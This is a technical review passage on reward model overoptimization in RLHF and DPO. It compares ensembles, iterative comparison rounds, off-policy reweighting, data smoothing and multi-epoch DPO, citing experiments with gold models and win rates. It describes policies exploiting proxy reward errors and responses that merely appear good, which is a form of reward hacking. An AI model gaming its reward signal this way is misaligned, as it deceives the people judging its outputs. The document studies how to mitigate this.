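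They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose one response gets scores of 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and 0.2, and another gets 1.5 from every model. The first response has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.5. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 1.5 to 0.2, and also under a variance penalty with a coefficient of 0.5, which lowers the first response's score to 1.35. The last two methods are pessimistic in the sense of the previous section.

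With best-of-n sampling, all three methods achieved a higher final gold reward than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the pessimistic methods avoided it, at least up to the largest n tested (12,500).

Overoptimization was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The pessimistic methods reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final performance. Ensembles therefore allow more optimization against the same judgments, but taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model does not score the response too high. Since all five models learn from the same pairs, they may well share some errors.

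### Old comparisons across four rounds

The usual remedy for overoptimization is to collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the total distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final gold reward is higher by β · d · log k than after a single round over the same distance. A second round adds 0.69 · β · d, a third adds 0.41 · β · d, and a fourth adds 0.29 · β · d. They did not test this prediction, and it does not cover what to do with the comparisons from earlier rounds.

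Wolf and colleagues studied that choice directly. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxies 70 or 160 million, and their gold model 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. They then trained a new reward model for five epochs and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.0001). They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

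To compare ways of handling the data, the researchers restarted the policy from the supervised model in every round and used only the newest reward model:

| Training data for the reward model | Comparisons in round four | Gold reward in round four |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than round one at high KL divergence |
| Sample from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than with the latest round only |
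| All rounds combined | 4,000 | Highest, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The first-round policy collapsed beyond about 200 nats, and its gold reward fell below that of the supervised model. All three approaches prevented this by the fourth round. However, gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained with every approach.

Adding older comparisons to the full latest batch produced a clear gain, but replacing part of the batch with them made little difference. Each round restarted the policy from the supervised model, which may be one reason the older comparisons stayed useful. The first round had compared that model's responses, so each new policy began by producing responses similar to those in the first round's data.

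The combined dataset also gave the reward model four times as many updates, since the number of epochs was the same. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated epochs suggests that the extra updates alone did not cause the gain. The small size of each batch is a more serious complication, because a single round supplied 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed before they improved much on chance. That threshold comes from different models and may not apply exactly. A developer who collects 100,000 comparisons per round might gain much less from keeping old ones. Wolf and colleagues also did not test 3,000 old comparisons against 3,000 additional new ones, so their results do not show how much fresh data the old data could replace.

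Training on every comparison takes more compute as the data accumulates, so Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models and combining them instead. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' weights to make a single model. With 70-million-parameter proxies, neither kind of averaging clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the result from combining all the data. These two methods require running every old reward model during policy training, which offsets part of the compute saved.

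The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the supervised model, continuing from the last policy, and starting from a mixture of the weights that the last policy had at the beginning and end of its round. Restarting was the most reliable. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor did not recover. Their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the same way of sampling data produced steady improvement when the policy restarted. Performance with the mixture improved from round to round, but the most badly overoptimized runs did not recover. Restarting also discards any real improvement from earlier rounds, which the policy must then learn again.

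Average rewards can conceal errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled each set of scores to mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2 · E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are proxy scores, s and s′ are gold scores, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 for distant ones. The result is 0 when the two distributions match. In every round the discrepancy fell at first and then rose again at high KL divergence, with the fastest rise in the first round. Even the later reward models became less reliable once the policy had moved far enough away.

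This measure ignores which response received which score, so if the gold scores are spread symmetrically around their mean, a proxy that ranks every response in exactly the wrong order has an MMD of 0. A low MMD therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward model. In the fourth round, for example, training on only the latest comparisons gave a consistently low MMD but lower gold reward than training on all of them.

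### Giving old labels new weights

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept a single set of comparisons and changed how heavily each one was weighted in training. They argue that when a reward model lacks the capacity to match people's preferences everywhere, ordinary training makes it most accurate on responses that the original policy often wrote. As the policy changes, the model needs to be accurate on different responses, so even unlimited comparisons of the original kind would not produce the right reward model for the later policy.

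The correction multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)] / [π₁(y⁺|x) · π₁(y⁻|x)]

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the one that wrote the responses. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times. If it is half as likely to write each, the pair counts a quarter as much. Training proceeds in stages. After every 100,000 samples, the method refits the reward model to the same labels with new weights and makes the current policy the new reference model. The policy then continues from where it was.

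The Reddit summarization experiments used a separate 8-billion-parameter gold model. A 1-billion-parameter policy won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries after standard RLHF and 73.6% after two refits, averaged over three seeds. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. The gains on short chatbot instructions were only about three points. Each refit also helped less than the one before. In one series of summarization runs, the win rate was 59.7% after standard RLHF and 68.6%, 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9% after one to four refits. The fourth refit added half a point, too little to distinguish from noise in a single run.

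About two thirds of this improvement came from updating the reference model rather than from the weights. Ackermann and colleagues tested a version that updated the reference model but kept the original reward model. It won 67.5% of comparisons, against 59.6% for standard RLHF and 71.7% for the full method with two refits. Updating the reference model also weakens the total KL penalty, as expected from the theory of repeated resets. Weaker penalties in standard RLHF helped too, but did not match the full method.

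Raw weights vary enormously because they are products of probability ratios over every word fragment, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which left only small differences between them. A pair that had become e⁵⁰ times as likely under the new policy then counted only about 5% more than an unchanged pair. Other exponents gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% in single runs, with no clear trend. That spread is about as large as the four-point gain left to attribute to reweighting, so these experiments provide only weak evidence that the weights helped.

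Stronger weights would follow the theory more closely but would need much more data. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. A maximum weight of 10 would therefore take about 100 times as many comparisons as a maximum weight of 1 to reach the same bound. The method also requires the original policy's probability for every stored response, which is often unavailable, and no weighting can fill gaps in the dataset's coverage.

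Continuing from the last policy worked well in these experiments but failed in Wolf and colleagues', probably because the policies had been optimized to different degrees before the next stage. Ackermann and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05 in their main runs, 500 times that of Wolf and colleagues, although differences in reward scale make the two hard to compare exactly. Continuing seems safe while the policy is still improving but risky once it has overoptimized.

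### Repeating a preference with fresh responses

A developer can also repeat the same preference without repeating any data. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, simulated users who always prefer the newest model. They first used DPO on 100 pairs to give a 4-billion-parameter model a trait, such as superstitious optimism about luck or a mystical, effusive tone they called "bliss". In each later cycle, the latest model wrote new chosen responses and the original model wrote new rejected ones. The main runs used 40 to 160 pairs per cycle and trained on each pair once.

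When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, the luck and bliss traits grew, and in some runs reached an extreme. Cynicism about human nature grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice barely changed. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow, except in a run with 600 pairs per cycle and a constant learning rate, where they stopped growing after the second cycle.

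Roe and colleagues regenerated the responses every cycle, so their experiment does not measure the effect of reusing old pairs. It shows that fresh responses offer no protection if the labels always reflect the same preference. The result resembles the theoretical effect of resetting the reference model, since the continuing runs used the previous model as the reference at each step. But the restarted runs changed both the starting weights and the reference model, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of DPO cycles that build on one another.

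The measurements also show how a model can deteriorate without an obvious fall in its scores. GPT-4o-mini's coherence ratings stayed high in most of the continuing luck runs while the trait grew. By the fourth cycle, however, sentences in some continuing runs had become far shorter, and one bliss model wrote in fragments such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." The evidence is limited to one small model for DPO, 12 test prompts per trait and a single judge.

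### What a gold model leaves out

The models in these experiments are small. Wolf and colleagues justify their 410-million-parameter policy partly by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at nearly the same KL divergence. Two sizes are weak evidence that the result holds for much larger policies. Larger proxy reward models also overoptimized less in Gao and colleagues' runs, so figures such as 200 nats should not serve as limits for other systems. The ranking of the methods is more likely to carry over, but the results from combining old reward models show that it can also change with scale.

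A gold model is also much more consistent than a group of people. It gives each response one score, so its preferences are never circular, and without added noise it always labels the same pair the same way. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random adds noise but does not reproduce human errors, which are often systematic. Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want. A policy can learn to exploit that weakness, and an experiment that defines the gold score as the truth cannot detect it.

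The gold and proxy models may also share weaknesses, since both are usually language models adapted in similar ways. If both overrate the same kind of response, the gold reward will keep rising even as people would find the responses worse. Ackermann and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as both annotator and judge. The win rate rose from 57.0% with standard RLHF to 70.4% with two refits, so the improvement did not depend on one particular gold model. But GPT-4.1 nano is also a language model, and the policy it judged had been trained on its annotations.

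## Experiments that repeat passes over public preference datasets

A gold model makes it easy to evaluate a policy throughout training, but its labels are cleaner than those in most real datasets, so public preference datasets are a harder test of repetition. This section refers repeatedly to two of them, OpenAI's human comparisons of Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. Reward models tend to overfit such data after one or two epochs. DPO results are less consistent, with some policies improving for three epochs and others getting worse before finishing the first.

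### Why reward models usually get one epoch

The one-epoch rule goes back to OpenAI, which trained its summarization reward models for a single epoch in 2020 and did the same for InstructGPT in 2022. The InstructGPT team found that more epochs clearly raised the validation loss (the loss on held-out comparisons), while moderate changes to the learning rate made little difference. But the team trained its supervised model for 16 epochs, even though its validation loss had begun to rise after one, because people preferred the results.

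A reward model's loss can rise even as it ranks responses more accurately. If it ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and the two scores in every pair differ by 1, its average loss is 0.61. If more training raises its accuracy to 72% but also widens every margin to 3, the loss rises to 0.89, because the log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Overconfidence can still harm the policy by weakening the KL penalty, since tripling every reward score has the same effect on the optimal policy as cutting the KL coefficient β to a third.

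Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, attribute the damage from extra epochs to responses that appear in very few comparisons. In their main example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first should win 73% of the time against either of the others. A thousand comparisons estimate that percentage well, but a single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring the third response. If it does, a reward model trained to convergence scores the third response infinitely higher than the first, because every comparison between them favors the third. A policy that fully optimizes this score then always gives a response with a true reward of 0.

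Stopping early limits the damage because a rare comparison has little chance to change the scores. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first response has about 731 wins and 269 losses against the second, a balance of +462. The third response can have at most +1, so the first ranks highest even if it lost its only comparison with the third. But the second response has a balance of about −462 even though it is no worse than the third, so the scores are still far from accurate. An epoch of real training also takes many steps, so this result explains why early stopping helps but doesn't prove that one epoch is best.

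### Letting the reward model soften its labels

Zhu and colleagues designed their method, Iterative Data Smoothing, to allow more epochs without this damage. After each epoch it updates the labels as well as the model:

new label = (1 − s) · old label + s · P

Here P is the probability that the updated reward model assigns to the recorded winner, and s controls how fast the labels change. Every label starts at 1. The experiments with language models used s = 0.7.

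If the model gives a recorded winner a 60% chance after the first epoch, the new label is 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.72. The ideal margin for that label is log(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94, so the next epoch has a finite target. For a mislabeled pair, the model might give the recorded winner only a 20% chance. The next epoch then trains toward 44% instead of 100%, and the pair's weight in the update, which is the gap between label and prediction, shrinks from 0.80 to 0.24. Smoothing therefore counteracts the growing influence of flipped labels on later passes. However, it treats a correct label the same way if the model has not yet learned the preference behind it, so it may also erase legitimate but unusual preferences.

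The method depends on scores and labels changing at different speeds. When a dataset compares two responses many times, their scores approach the right values before the labels have moved much. When it compares them rarely, the labels drift toward 50% first and the scores stay close together. If training continued indefinitely in the simple setting that Zhu and colleagues analyze, every label would end at 50% and every response would have the same score, so smoothing also needs a stopping point. A variant that in theory preserves the true rewards overfitted and performed worse in preliminary tests.

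The main experiment used prompts and responses from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters relabeled the response pairs. The researchers then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, whereas the test loss with smoothing kept falling until it leveled off. The researchers also trained a small policy against each reward model. The gold reward started to fall within a few thousand steps with ordinary reward models, but continued to grow with those trained using smoothing.

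Both methods used the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, so smoothing outperformed early stopping, not just overtraining. In a second experiment with Reddit summaries, ordinary training lowered the reward models' test accuracy only slightly, but the resulting policies still differed clearly in gold reward, so a developer who looked only at held-out accuracy could have missed the benefit of smoothing.

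The test loss may have fallen steadily partly because, after each epoch, the procedure restored the checkpoint that had done best so far on a separate validation set. This undid any epoch that had made the model worse. The experiments also relied on a gold model, so they don't show whether people would prefer the resulting policies.

Gao and colleagues saw no such harm from four epochs, perhaps because their labels contained no errors. Zhu and colleagues drew each winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the lower-scoring response often won when the scores were close. The two studies also used different models, data and measures, so label errors are only a possible explanation for the different results.

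### DPO can get worse during the first epoch

DPO policies can deteriorate before they have seen any pair twice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. The researchers used DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), whose loss stops pushing a pair apart once its margin reaches 1. They tried seven values of β with each method. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model, giving it a larger KL budget. GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

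With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. Most runs with large budgets reached their highest win rate after about a quarter of the data, then declined while their KL divergence kept rising. Each update used 128 pairs, so a full epoch took about 720 updates. The peak came after roughly 180, soon after the learning rate reached its full value at update 150. The researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peaks may have come somewhat earlier or later.

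Repetition cannot have caused this decline, because every pair was new when the policy trained on it. The epoch is therefore a poor unit for deciding when to stop, because how far a policy moves in one epoch depends on the dataset's size, the batch size, the learning rate and β. At β = 0.1, for example, a pair reaches a margin of 1 when its gap is 10 nats. At β = 0.01 the gap must reach 100 nats, and the pair keeps pushing the policy strongly until then.

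The 1-billion-parameter policies fared worst, moving much further from the reference model than the larger ones under the same settings and showing signs of overoptimization almost immediately. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than the other methods, and its largest policy showed little or no decline. IPO's finite target for each pair would explain this only in part, since SLiC also stops rewarding wider margins but performed much like DPO. IPO also penalizes margins that overshoot the target, which SLiC does not, and this may be the more important difference.

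With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so a small drop between two checkpoints could be due to chance. The main evidence for overoptimization is that the same pattern appears across methods and model sizes. It also appeared when the researchers used DPO and SLiC to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's comparisons.

A developer could not have found the peak from the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, the win rate had no discernible relationship with either the loss or the share of pairs the policy ranked correctly. Larger IPO models ranked more pairs correctly and wrote better summaries, which produced a weak correlation overall. That correlation would not help a developer choose between checkpoints of a single model.

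### Why chosen responses can become less likely

DPO's loss allows a chosen response to lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more, and this often happens. Pal and colleagues described the problem in *Smaug* (2024). The model DPO starts from is part of the cause.

Developers often train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses before DPO begins. If this works well, the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model. Their average change in log-probability is then approximately

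E[log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x))] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Averaged over the reference model's responses, the log-ratio of policy probability to reference probability is minus a KL divergence, so it is zero when the two models match and negative otherwise. For example, if the reference model gives two good responses 50% each and the policy shifts them to 80% and 20%, the average is 0.5 · log 1.6 + 0.5 · log 0.4, or −0.22 nats, even though one response has become considerably more likely.

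Some decline in the probability of chosen responses is therefore a normal side effect of learning. In the Pythia runs, win rates rose at first as this probability fell, but dropped once it had fallen far enough. The approximation gives no threshold at which the decline becomes harmful.

Similarity between the two responses is another reason. When they share most of their wording, or when the model represents them in nearly the same way, an update that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the chosen one less likely. Razin and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". The model then ranks the pair correctly but is more likely to give the opposite answer.

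When the recorded responses lose probability, other responses gain it, but DPO's loss does not determine which ones, as in the earlier three-response example. Conflicting labels cause the same problem. If one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the loss can be equally low whether the policy splits all its probability between A and B or gives nearly all of it to a third response, C, which nobody has judged.

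The Pythia study also tested this with a small recurrent network that chose short sequences of actions. The network first learned to imitate three sequences and was then trained on a single preference pair with DPO, IPO or SLiC. At β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, often concentrating it on a few. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently, as expected if many policies fit the pair equally well. A single pair exaggerates the problem, since a larger dataset would rule out more of those policies.

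### Several epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback

Barla and colleagues trained supervised models of 7, 8 and 34 billion parameters with DPO over successive epochs on UltraFeedback, with β set to 0.1. After each epoch, the policy answered 805 varied prompts from AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B compared its answers with those of the starting model. For every starting model, DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped substantially.

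The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses often accompanied better responses. The earlier calculation for reward models shows how this can happen. A policy's loss can rise because it has become more confident about the pairs it ranks wrongly, even while its responses improve. A developer who stops at the lowest validation loss may miss some useful training.

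Timings reported by Barla and colleagues suggest that developers can monitor response quality during training, although they reject early stopping as a solution on the grounds that developers cannot. One epoch of DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model took 3.61 hours. Generating and judging answers to all 805 prompts took about half an hour on a single GPU, even with their slower ensemble, so checking quality after every epoch would add about 14% to the training time. The developer would need separate prompts for the final evaluation, since choosing the best of several checkpoints on one set of prompts overstates that checkpoint's quality.

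Their alternative, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), is the ensemble method introduced earlier. It trains each policy on a separate part of the data. The policies share the same frozen model and differ only in their low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that amount to about 0.5% to 1.5% of the parameters. Each policy minimizes a DPO loss modified slightly to allow for ties. Under the setting used in the main experiments, two responses with a margin of zero each have a 47.6% chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is 4.8%.

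To write a response, the method takes the lowest probability that any policy gives to each possible next token, then rescales these values so that they sum to one. The following example has two policies and three possible tokens:

| Token | First policy | Second policy | Lower value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 10% | 14% |

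Averaging would give token C a probability of 25%, but taking the minimum reduces it to 14% because only the second policy favors it. The policies learned from different pairs, unlike Coste and colleagues' reward models, so they are unlikely to have memorized the same labeling errors. But all of PEPO's policies start from the same model, so they may share its weaknesses.

PEPO's win rates rose and then stabilized with three parts for the Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Using more parts lowered the performance of the smaller models, because each policy had fewer pairs to learn from. Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with two earlier remedies, the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues and DPO with an added imitation term, taking each method at its best epoch:

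| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared method | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so variation between prompts alone is unlikely to explain PEPO's lead over the chi-squared method. But all experiments used the same random seed, and the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

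PEPO and DPO policies make different numbers of updates per epoch, which complicates comparing them over time. With the data split into three parts and the same batch size, each PEPO policy makes a third as many updates per epoch as a DPO policy, so after three epochs it has made as many as DPO makes in one. Some of PEPO's stability could therefore come from slower training rather than from combining the policies. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of updates would separate these explanations.

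A slower version of PEPO proposes complete responses and is more likely to accept those to which all the policies give high probability. As training continued, its acceptance rate fell toward zero, and evaluating the 8-billion-parameter model took about 80 hours instead of 1.25. The policies had evidently diverged, as they would if later passes over the data taught each one the accidental features of its own pairs. However, small disagreements compound over long responses. If 98% of the probability remains at each of 200 tokens, less than 2% remains for the whole response.

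PEPO also has a drawback for developers who train in rounds. Its output comes from several policies together rather than one set of weights, so the combined policy cannot simply become the starting point of the next round. Barla and colleagues recommend PEPO for the last step of training.

### Why Zephyr improved for three epochs

*Zephyr* also used UltraFeedback and got its strongest model from three epochs of DPO, despite clear overfitting. It evaluated the model on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, and on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares them with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

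| Training | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| With one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| With three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

One epoch of training barely changed the AlpacaEval win rate, while the three-epoch run scored 4.5 points higher than the one-epoch run. The standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points, so the gain is probably real. However, the two runs already differed during the first epoch, because the learning rate declined over the planned length of each run. In the three-epoch run, it was still fairly high when the first epoch ended.

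The starting model also affected whether several passes over the same pairs hurt performance. Longer DPO training made performance worse when the supervised model had trained for more than one epoch. The training method mattered too, since one epoch of imitating the top-rated UltraFeedback responses lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 85.7% to 78.5%.

Several possible reasons for the clash with Barla and colleagues can be checked against the settings of the two projects:

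| Setting | Zephyr | Barla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 at its peak | 0.00001 |
| Pairs per update | 32 | 64 |
| Trained weights | All | Low-rank adapters |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
| Opponent in comparisons | text-davinci-003 | The starting model |

Both projects used the same dataset and β, so neither can explain the difference. The type of starting model is also unlikely to explain it, since Barla and colleagues included supervised models from Zephyr's developers. Their experiments used a learning rate 20 times Zephyr's, which could cause overoptimization sooner, but low-rank adapters usually need a higher rate than full training, so the two rates are not directly comparable. A low rate also does not always prevent decline, since the Pythia runs used the same peak rate as Zephyr and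 many with large KL budgets still declined after a quarter of an epoch.

Zephyr's later epochs could have looked better than they were because GPT-4 both rated the training responses and evaluated the finished model. Learning GPT-4's particular preferences would have raised the scores. Zephyr's developers acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favor wordy answers and models trained on its outputs, and longer responses may account for part of the gain. Zephyr's supervised model also already beat the comparison model, text-davinci-003, about 86% of the time, which left limited room to measure further improvement.

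The simplest explanation is that Zephyr's developers may have stopped training before the decline began, since DPO also improved for the first few epochs in Barla and colleagues' experiments. Extending Zephyr's recipe to six or more epochs and having both judges score every checkpoint would test this.

Training length cannot explain why DPO declined so much sooner on Reddit summaries. Summarization is a narrower task than answering the varied prompts in UltraFeedback, so a policy may need fewer updates to learn what it can from the comparisons. The early declines also occurred mainly with large KL budgets, which may have contributed to them. Huang and colleagues found that a second epoch reduced the win rate on the same task at β = 0.05, half of Zephyr's value, which fits either explanation.

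### Why prompts with checkable answers tolerate more repetition

In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, developers can repeat the same prompts many times. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan et al., 2025) found that repeating a limited set of good problems worked well, and that the total number of updates mattered more than the number of distinct problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang et al., 2025) reported large gains on mathematics benchmarks from training on a single problem, although better answer formatting accounted for much of the improvement. Only the prompt and its correct answer repeat. The policy writes new attempts each time and a program grades them, so the feedback always concerns the current policy's responses. If the policy solves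 a problem 20% of the time, 16 attempts contain about three correct ones. Once it solves the problem every time, all attempts get the same grade, and methods that score attempts relative to each other get no further training signal from that problem. DPO has no such stopping point for a stored preference pair, because its loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses widens. Developers can use a reward model to grade new open-ended responses, but the policy can then learn to exploit that model's errors, which is much harder when a program checks the answer.

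## Experiments that apply old comparisons to a newer model

When a newer model trains on old preference pairs and fails to improve, the cause may be repetition or a mismatch between the recorded responses and those the model would write itself. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of mismatch. An initial shift exists before training if another model wrote the responses, and a gradual shift develops as training changes the policy. Reusing old pairs on a newer model involves both shifts, and training for several epochs adds repetition.

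### Separating mismatch from repetition

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of running DPO on Reddit summaries. One used a fixed set of human comparisons. In the other, the policy, a small PaLM 2 model, wrote two new summaries at each step and a larger PaLM 2 model picked the better one. The policy trained on fixed data improved until about step 3,500 and then deteriorated sharply, while the one trained on fresh data kept improving.

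The decline could come from mismatched data, repetition or both. Each step used 128 pairs, so if the researchers trained on all of the roughly 92,000 pairs in that dataset, the policy had trained on each one almost five times by step 3,500.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, separated the effect of the data's content from the effect of when the policy trains on it. They first trained a policy with IPO on its own fresh responses, which a preference model labeled, and saved every pair in order. A standard run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step produces 128,000 pairs. Training a second policy on the saved pairs in the original order reproduced the first run. They then shuffled the pairs and trained again. The prompts, responses and labels were the same, but the policy now learned from responses written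 at earlier or later stages of the original run. On three of four datasets, shuffling removed most of the advantage of fresh data.

Mismatch can therefore reduce the benefit of preference data even without extra repetition. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs slightly, however, performance stayed the same, and it fell considerably only with heavier shuffling. Neither team compared one epoch of training with several on both matched and mismatched pairs, which would show how much repetition and mismatch each contribute and whether they make each other worse.

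### Why fresh responses helped

Tang and colleagues' experiments used policies with 770 million parameters and an 11-billion-parameter gold model. The fixed-data policies learned directly from the gold model's labels. The fresh-data policies learned from a preference model trained on those same labels, so they had no additional information about what the gold model preferred. Fresh responses still led to a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. The researchers tested five possible explanations:

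| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data cover more kinds of responses | Train on the shuffled pairs from the fresh-data run | Little improvement, except on chatbot conversations |
| The fixed responses are too poor | Use pairs written by a well-trained policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| The preference model judges pairs more accurately than a policy does | Compare the policies' accuracy with their win rates | The preference model was more accurate, but better accuracy did not go with better responses |
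| Losses that contrast two responses are at fault | Imitate only the preferred response | The gap remained, except on chatbot conversations |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The evidence against coverage is weaker than it appears in the table. When the policies only imitated preferred responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as fresh data. Larger policies also benefited more from the shuffled pairs on two of three tasks. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for today's models, which are much larger than any in this study.

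In the test of response quality, preference pairs hardly helped, even though they came from a far better policy than the one being trained and the gold model had labeled them. Pairs worked better when the starting model had written at least one of the two responses. A developer who reuses excellent responses from a stronger system may therefore gain less than one who compares the current model's own responses.

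### New judgments or an old reward model

When old comparisons no longer match a newer model's responses, a developer can collect new judgments of new responses, score new responses with an old reward model, or keep the old pairs and change the training objective. Tang and colleagues' results support using an old reward model, since their policies trained on fresh data outperformed the others without any new gold labels. But the preference model became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from those the preference model was trained on.

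To measure what new judgments add, Guo and colleagues trained another policy on its own fresh responses but used a fixed reward model to choose the better response in each pair. This policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on fresh judgments from the large PaLM 2 model. The reward model had learned from that same model's judgments, so different preferences are unlikely to explain the gap. Part of the gap could still come from errors the reward model made from the start.

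Fresh judgments help only if they are good enough. When human raters compared summaries, they preferred the policy trained with fresh judgments 64% of the time and the fixed-data policy 8% of the time, with the rest tied. The researchers compared the best version of each policy, so the late collapse cannot explain the result. However, the benefit depended heavily on the annotator. In automated comparisons against the fixed-data policy, the fresh-data policy won 82% with the large annotator and 47% with a medium-sized one. It won only 36% with an annotator the size of the policy, so old human labels were more useful than new labels from a weak model.

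Cost limits this approach when people do the judging. Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples before the policy's behavior visibly changed. Researchers have since looked for ways to use fewer. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) mixed responses from the current model into an older dataset, using them only as rejected responses. With 10% fresh data, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% brought no further gain. When the chosen responses were poor, 10% fresh data raised the win rate by only about two points.

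*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) combines new judgments with a proxy reward model. In one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment research while another copy of Haiku scores them. Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert and gives the scoring model written feedback during training. A written critique can carry more information than a choice between two responses, so training may need fewer expert judgments.

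### Keeping old pairs and changing the objective

Changing the objective makes sense when the old responses are worse overall but still better in some respect. Dhaipule and colleagues call such data stale and built StalePO for it. The same pairs can be stale for one model and not for another.

In Amazon's data, the rejected response is the raw output of an older translation system and the chosen one is a human correction of it. Editors usually change only what they must. In the English-to-Hindi data, 55% of corrections were closer in wording to the old system's output and 24% were closer to the new model's. Training the new model to imitate these corrections would therefore teach it some of the old system's tendencies.

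The newer model was GPT-OSS, which has 120 billion parameters. Dhaipule and colleagues trained small adapters on about 24,000 English-to-Hindi pairs, which they had filtered for corrections of style and punctuation. They trained each method for up to four epochs, tuned its settings separately and used validation data to choose when to stop, so too much repetition probably does not explain DPO's failure. DPO barely changed the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks, so it did no clear damage either.

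StalePO minimizes

σ(s⁺) − σ(s⁺ − s⁻) + λ · max(0, log(π_ref(y_b|x) / π(y_b|x)))

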